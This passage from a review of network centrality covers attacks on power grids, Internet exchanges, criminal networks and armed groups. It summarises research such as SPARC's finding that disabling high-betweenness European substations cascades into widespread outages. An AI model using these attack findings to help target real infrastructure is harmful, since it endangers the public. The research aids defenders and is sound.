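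Suppose four core routers are all linked to each other, each is also linked to two access routers of its own, and each access router serves 20 users. An access router then has 21 links and a core router has five. An attacker who targets the node with the highest degree hits an access router and cuts off 20 users, while hitting a core router would cut off two access routers and their 40 users. Betweenness would pick the core router, so the example shows a weakness of degree but not of every centrality measure. If each access router were linked to two core routers, losing any one core router would not disconnect any users.

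Greene wrote in *Science News* that if a few master routers direct the traffic, an attack on one could stop nearly all of it, but that the model of Doyle and colleagues has no such central hub.

### Searching for the worst attack

Infrastructure planners often compute the worst attack directly instead of ranking components. *Vulnerability-Based Optimal Grid Defense Strategies for Enhancing Cyber-Physical Energy System Resilience* (2025) describes the standard form of this problem for power grids. The attacker disables a limited number of components to maximise unmet demand, and the operator then adjusts generation to minimise it. The solution is a set of components, so it accounts for how they back each other up.

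The accuracy of a damage prediction for a power grid is limited by the electrical model behind it. *Vulnerability Analysis Evaluating Bilevel Optimal Power Flow Approaches for Multiple Load Cases* (2025) found that the usual simplified model, which leaves out voltage, missed more than 15 percent of the critical attacks identified with a more detailed model.

Shreedhar, Vermeulen and colleagues (2026), in *SPARC*, compared this approach with rankings on a map of Europe's power grid and its Internet exchange points, where networks pass traffic to each other. They assumed that each of 552 buildings hosting exchanges draws power from up to three nearby substations and goes offline only if all of them fail. They measured the loss as the number of exchange sites that go offline, counting an exchange once for each building it uses.

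An attacker who disables the best ten substations takes 167 of about 1,400 sites offline, all of them in Amsterdam and Frankfurt. The defender can first protect ten substations with backup power, and the attacker then chooses again:

| How the defender chooses ten substations | Sites offline after the best attack |
|---|---|
| No protection | 167 |
| Highest betweenness in the grid | 167 |
| Feeding the most buildings | 80 |
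| SPARC-SHIELD, which computes the worst attack at each step | 47 |

Choosing substations by grid betweenness achieves nothing because few of those with high betweenness supply an exchange. The second ranking does better, but four of the ten sites chosen with it are in Kyiv, Bucharest and Sofia, far from the attack. Once SPARC-SHIELD's choices protect Amsterdam and Frankfurt, the best attack is on Stockholm and Zurich instead.

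On the same map, betweenness is a good guide to which substations to disable to start a cascade. Disabling the 5 percent of substations with the highest betweenness directly cuts power to only 0.1 percent of sites, but it splits the grid into 646 islands. If only the largest island keeps its power, 52 percent of sites go dark. Under that assumption, cutting power to half of the sites takes 4.6 percent of substations chosen by betweenness, about 8 percent chosen by degree, or 25 percent chosen at random. The same ranking is useless to the defender in the table above because that defender faces a different kind of damage.

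Shreedhar and colleagues also found that an attacker who picks one substation at a time can underestimate the possible loss by up to 95 percent. This is probably because disabling one of a building's three substations does nothing by itself, so the first steps of a good attack look worthless.

The map uses assumed connections between buildings and substations because the real ones are private, although the assumed connections included the published supplier for 58 of 61 Dutch buildings. The cascade model also ignores how power flows, which is the main objection to using topology to analyze power grids.

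### When a cheap ranking is good enough

A ranking may be good enough when the defender can protect very few nodes. On the European map, SPARC-SHIELD beat every ranking only when the defender could protect more than two substations. With ten, it prevented 1.4 times as much loss from a deliberate attack as the best ranking did. For a cascade in which islands with enough generation kept their power, it prevented 5.9 times as much, because no ranking took generation into account.

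Missing data can justify using a centrality measure. *Topological Performance Measures as Surrogates for Physical Flow Models* (2013) notes that topological models need much less information than electrical ones, and that the most accurate electrical models are often impractical for large grids and many failure scenarios. An outsider with only a map of the lines may have no better measure than degree or betweenness.

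A grid operator usually has better information, and centrality may save only a trivial amount of time. Tiwari and colleagues ran their whole analysis of the 39-bus grid, including pairs of failures, eight patterns of demand and 75 possible new lines, in under a minute on an eight-core computer. They recommend centrality for narrowing larger searches, such as the 15,180 possible sets of three lines. But a rank correlation of 0.2 to 0.3 gives little assurance that this filter would keep the worst cases. Filtering by the power each line carries would be nearly as fast and much more reliable.

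Centrality works better for suggesting candidates that are then tested with a model of the damage. The fourth rule for monitoring a control system does this with only three candidates and takes about 30 percent of the time needed to find the optimum.

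## What real attackers and defenders choose

The games in earlier sections assume that both sides find their best plans, and most also assume that a removed node is gone for good. Both assumptions may be wrong for real people. Laboratory experiments can test the first, because the experimenter knows the best plan and can compare it with what subjects do. Evidence on the second is harder to get. Edgerton, Cranmer and Finomore (2022) note that most studies of how networks respond to shocks rely on simulated or observational data.

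### Defending a link that every attack must cross

In *Network defense and behavioral biases* (2021), Woods, Abdallah and colleagues gave 91 Purdue University students a network in which the most central link was the right one to defend. Two routes led from the attacker's starting point to a critical node, each with two links of its own followed by a last link that both shared. Students spread 24 units of defence over the five links, and a computer attacker that could see the defence took the weaker route. Students played each version of the game ten times and earned money for stopping attacks.

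In the basic version, x units on a link stop an attack there with probability 1 − e^(−x/18.2). An attack has to get past every link on its route, so the chances of getting past each one multiply, and only the total number of units along the route matters. Only units on the shared link count on both routes, so the best plan is to put all 24 there.

In another version the probability is (x/70)^0.4, which makes the first few units on any link much more effective than later ones. The best plan then changes:

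| Plan | Attacks stopped, basic version | Attacks stopped, when first units count most |
|---|---|---|
| All 24 units on the shared link | 73% | 65% |
| 16 on the shared link, 2 on each of the others | 67% | 74% |
| Spread evenly over the five links | 55% | 72% |

Only 26 percent of the students put everything on the shared link in the basic version. In a version with weaker defences but the same best plan, 16 percent did, and 14 percent did in the version where doing so is a mistake.

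Woods and colleagues expected students to spread their units too thinly because people tend to treat small probabilities as larger than they are, and large ones as smaller. This makes a few units on an outer link look more useful than they are. But even a student with a strong bias of this kind would put about 17 of the 24 units on the shared link in the basic version. In all three versions, about 40 percent of the students put less there than a very strong bias could explain.

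The students' choices on other networks suggest simpler reasons. One network had a link across the middle that was never worth defending, because any unit placed there weakened one of the main routes. Nearly half of the students still gave it more than one unit on average. Many seem to have spread their units evenly out of habit. Others preferred to stop attacks near the start or end of a route, although the computer announced the result all at once.

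Woods and colleagues also measured each student's bias separately. Students with a stronger bias put less on the shared link, as predicted, but they also put more on the useless link, where the bias should make no difference. The measure may therefore partly reflect how well a student understood the task.

In the versions where the shared link was the best choice, the students moved towards it slowly over the ten rounds. They were not security professionals and their opponent was a computer, so the experiment can't show how a company would defend its network. But it shows that people can fail to concentrate on a central point even when the rules make it the best choice.

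### Attacking a network seen only in part

In *The enemy you can't see*, McBride and Hewitt (2013) studied the attacker's side. Subjects chose one node to remove from a partly hidden network, aiming to remove as many links as possible. The damage equals the node's true degree, so ranking nodes by degree would be exactly right if subjects could see every link. Because they could not, the fifth premise, that the map is accurate, does not hold.

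Suppose the police know that a gang of ten is a star network but don't know who the hub is. If they have seen no links, a random arrest removes 1.8 links on average. If they have seen one link, one of the two people it connects is the hub, and arresting either removes five links on average. Two observed links reveal the hub, whose arrest removes all nine. The best strategy changes from a random choice to a targeted one as the police observe more links.

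McBride and Hewitt's optimal strategy likewise combines features of random failure and targeted attack, and it is riskier when less of the network is visible. Presumably the person with the most known contacts is then a poor target, and someone whose contacts are unknown may turn out to be a hub. The subjects' choices changed in the predicted direction, which is weaker evidence than showing that they usually picked the best node.

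### Arrests on the dark web

Police can rarely arrest people in the order of a centrality ranking. Between 2014 and 2016, the Brazilian Federal Police raided a dark-web forum whose members shared child abuse material. *Assessing police topological efficiency in a major sting operation on the dark web* (da Cunha, MacCarron and colleagues, 2020) maps the forum from records of who viewed which topics, then compares the real arrests with theoretical strategies for breaking up the network. The arrests did about as much damage to the network as removing people at random.

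A better ranking might not have helped much. Only 7.4 percent of the users shared relevant content, and breaking up this core completely would have required targeting about 60 percent of its members. The arrests in this study are real, but the study calculated their effect from the map and didn't measure what the remaining members did next.

Duxbury and Haynie (2020), in *The responsiveness of criminal networks to intentional attacks*, simulated how an online drug market would respond to attacks, using records of 16,847 sales among 7,295 users. They compared removing the users who were most important to the network's structure, removing large numbers of weakly connected users, and flooding the market with misleading signals. Targeting the important users worked when the attack was large. When the attack reached only a small part of the network, the other two methods deterred more buyers and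 more sales. This weakens the case for top-k targeting, which appeals mainly to attackers with limited means.

### Networks that rebuild

The two-clique network shows why replacement matters so much for centrality. Removing the go-between x disconnects 35 of the 55 pairs of nodes, while removing an ordinary clique member disconnects 10. But if the survivors add a single link between the cliques, they can all communicate again, and the loss from removing x falls to the 10 pairs that included it. Betweenness measures the loss before any repair, and a bridge may be the easiest part of a network to repair.

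In 2014, Duijn, Kashirin and Sloot simulated attacks on a Dutch cannabis-growing network that could recover from them, and concluded that disruption was relatively ineffective. *The Paradox of Intervention*, a more recent Dutch study by van Elteren, Vasconcelos and Lees (2025), uses police intelligence on 295 people, the 603 links between them, and their roles in the drug trade, such as trader or electrician. People were mostly linked to others with different roles, and a few had far more links than the rest.

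The standard version of the model simulates 30 people, who each decide whether to take part in crime and whom to link to. A criminal gains from every complete team, with one person in each role, that can be formed from their contacts and their contacts' contacts. Costs also grow with the number of possible teams, because a well-connected criminal is more visible. An arrest cuts all of one person's links. Afterwards the others become more cautious and link only to people they can reach through an existing contact.

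Van Elteren and colleagues chose whom to arrest by degree, closeness, betweenness or role, or at random. Arresting the people with the highest betweenness was among the most effective ways to reduce crime. At first it reduced the number of criminals and the number of links, but the effect faded as the network adapted. After random arrests, many networks returned to their earlier state. Choosing whom to arrest by role sometimes lowered crime and sometimes raised it.

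In some runs, the survivors had fewer links but committed more crime. This is the worst result for anyone using centrality, because the network becomes more active while the police's map shows less of it.

The links and roles in this study come from real investigations, but everything after an arrest is simulated. The researchers fitted the model to a single network that pooled more than a decade of data, so they never compared a real network before and after arrests. They also assumed that everyone in the data was an active criminal.

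The real case cited is Operation Venetic, in which police in Britain, France and the Netherlands infiltrated an encrypted messaging platform and made more than 800 arrests in 2020. The drug trade recovered quickly. Within months, Dutch authorities reported very large drug seizures in Rotterdam, and British drug markets soon reached record levels. The case is weak evidence about centrality, though, because the police were presumably arresting people whose messages they could read.

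The University of Amsterdam's *Could police crackdowns actually help criminal networks* (2025) concludes that targeting central people can work, but only under specific conditions. It recommends continued monitoring and adjustment after an intervention instead of a single large operation. This resembles recalculating centrality after each removal, except that the new scores must also include links that didn't exist before.

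Traders were the most common members of the Dutch network and electricians were rare, so a trader with many contacts may be easier to replace than an electrician with few. A measure based on links alone would not show this.

### Armed groups in the Congo

Survivors can also make up for a lost node by increasing their own effort. In *Networks in Conflict*, König, Rohner and colleagues (2017) estimated this effect for 80 armed groups in the Second Congo War and its aftermath, from 1998 to 2010. They measured each group's effort by the number of clashes it took part in each year. They identified allies and enemies from expert reports, supplemented by records of which groups fought together or against each other.

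In their model, a group's strength is its own effort plus a fraction β of its allies' efforts, minus a fraction γ of its enemies' efforts. Groups compete for shares of a prize in proportion to their strength. A group can therefore fight less when its allies fight more, and has to fight more when its enemies do. In the simplest version, equilibrium effort is proportional to a centrality score c(i) that solves

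c(i) = g(i) − β · (sum of c over allies of i) + γ · (sum of c over enemies of i)

where g(i) = 1 / (1 + β · number of allies − γ · number of enemies). This is a relative of Katz–Bonacich centrality in which links to enemies raise the score and links to allies lower it.

Allies and enemies may also fight at the same time because the same events affect them all. To separate the two explanations, König and colleagues used rainfall in the territories of each group's allies and enemies. Heavy rain makes farm work more rewarding and roads harder to use, so groups there fight less, for reasons unrelated to the group being studied. They estimated that a group takes part in 0.083 more clashes for each extra clash involving an enemy and 0.114 fewer for each extra clash involving an ally. One passage in the paper swaps these two numbers, but that would make g(i) negative for some groups, which the model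 doesn't allow.

They then calculated how much total fighting would fall if one group left the war, following the key-player method of Ballester and colleagues. They did not consider removing the Congolese army or police.

| Group | Enemies | Allies | Share of fighting | Fall in fighting if removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCD-Goma (rebels backed by Rwanda) | 14 | 4 | 8.7% | 15.1% |
| RCD-Kisangani (rebels backed by Uganda) | 13 | 5 | 6.0% | 9.4% |
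| Rwanda | 17 | 9 | 5.3% | 6.6% |
| Lord's Resistance Army | 6 | 1 | 4.1% | 5.6% |
| FDLR (Rwandan Hutu rebels) | 5 | 6 | 6.6% | 5.5% |
| Uganda | 13 | 9 | 4.3% | 4.3% |

Rwanda and Uganda have the most links, but removing RCD-Goma reduces fighting by more than the sum of the reductions from removing each of them separately. g(i) is 3.4 for RCD-Goma and 1.06 for Uganda, mainly because Uganda has more allies. The Lord's Resistance Army has only seven links but ranks fourth.

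Removing Rwanda and RCD-Goma together reduces fighting by 24 percent, about an eighth more than the sum of their separate effects.

These calculations keep every alliance and enmity fixed. König and colleagues also let the remaining groups choose new allies and enemies, using a model of how such relationships form:

| Groups removed | Share of fighting | Fall with fixed relationships | Fall when relationships change |
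|---|---|---|---|
| All 29 foreign groups | 28% | 27% | 41% |
| Rwanda, Uganda and their associates (10 groups) | 34% | 46% | 33% |
| The 16 groups with more than five enemies | 80% | 68% | 72% |

Removing some groups can change the relationships among the rest, which can reduce or increase fighting. In the typical simulation, removing the foreign groups left the others with eight fewer enmities and eight more alliances, so they fought less. Removing Rwanda, Uganda and their associates had the opposite effect, leaving the others with four more enmities and four fewer alliances. In the last row, which is a form of top-k targeting, the remaining groups make up for part of the loss by fighting more.

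Weakening groups reduces total fighting much less than removing them. If an arms embargo made fighting ten times as expensive for RCD-Goma, total fighting would fall by only about 3 percent. Embargoes typically cut the targeted group's fighting by 40 to 60 percent, but other groups then fought more, and in some cases total fighting rose.

This study uses observed clashes to estimate how groups react to one another, then models the effect of removing a group. The results are sensitive to these estimates. When β and γ move by one standard deviation in either direction, the modelled effect of removing the Interahamwe, a Hutu militia, ranges from a 2.4 percent reduction in fighting to a 1.7 percent increase. Removing RCD-Goma reduces fighting throughout the same range, by between 12.5 and 18.1 percent. Errors in the map of links between groups also affect the estimates. In a test by König and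 colleagues, mismeasuring about a tenth of the links led them to underestimate γ by 23 percent and β by 12 percent.

### What intruders go for

Aggarwal et al. (2024) observe that much less is known about the cognition of attackers in cybersecurity than about that of defenders. Pal and colleagues based their simulated attacker on "crown jewels" reports, which are practitioners' claims about what intruders want. A company's most valuable database may have few connections, and an intruder may reach it through whichever machine is least protected.

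The students at Purdue also played the attacker in a preliminary task, choosing between two routes to a target. In one example, the first route had two links that an attack would get past 42 and 41 percent of the time. The second had one link with a 6 percent chance and one that was certain to let the attack through. An attack would therefore succeed 17 percent of the time on the first route and 6 percent on the second. Based on their estimated biases, at most about a fifth of the students would choose the second route. Most of them could therefore recognise the weaker defence when they knew the odds, but real intruders usually have to discover the odds themselves.

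*Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)* (2025) describes experiments in which people attacked a network containing psychological triggers designed to mislead them. Compared with a control group, they sent a smaller share of their commands to machines on the true path to the target. They also did not get as far into the network, although that difference was barely statistically significant. Intruders choose targets based on what they believe about the network, and a defender can influence those beliefs.

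Neither experiment tested whether intruders prefer well-connected machines to weakly guarded ones. A defender deciding between protecting hubs and closing easy entry points would need that comparison.
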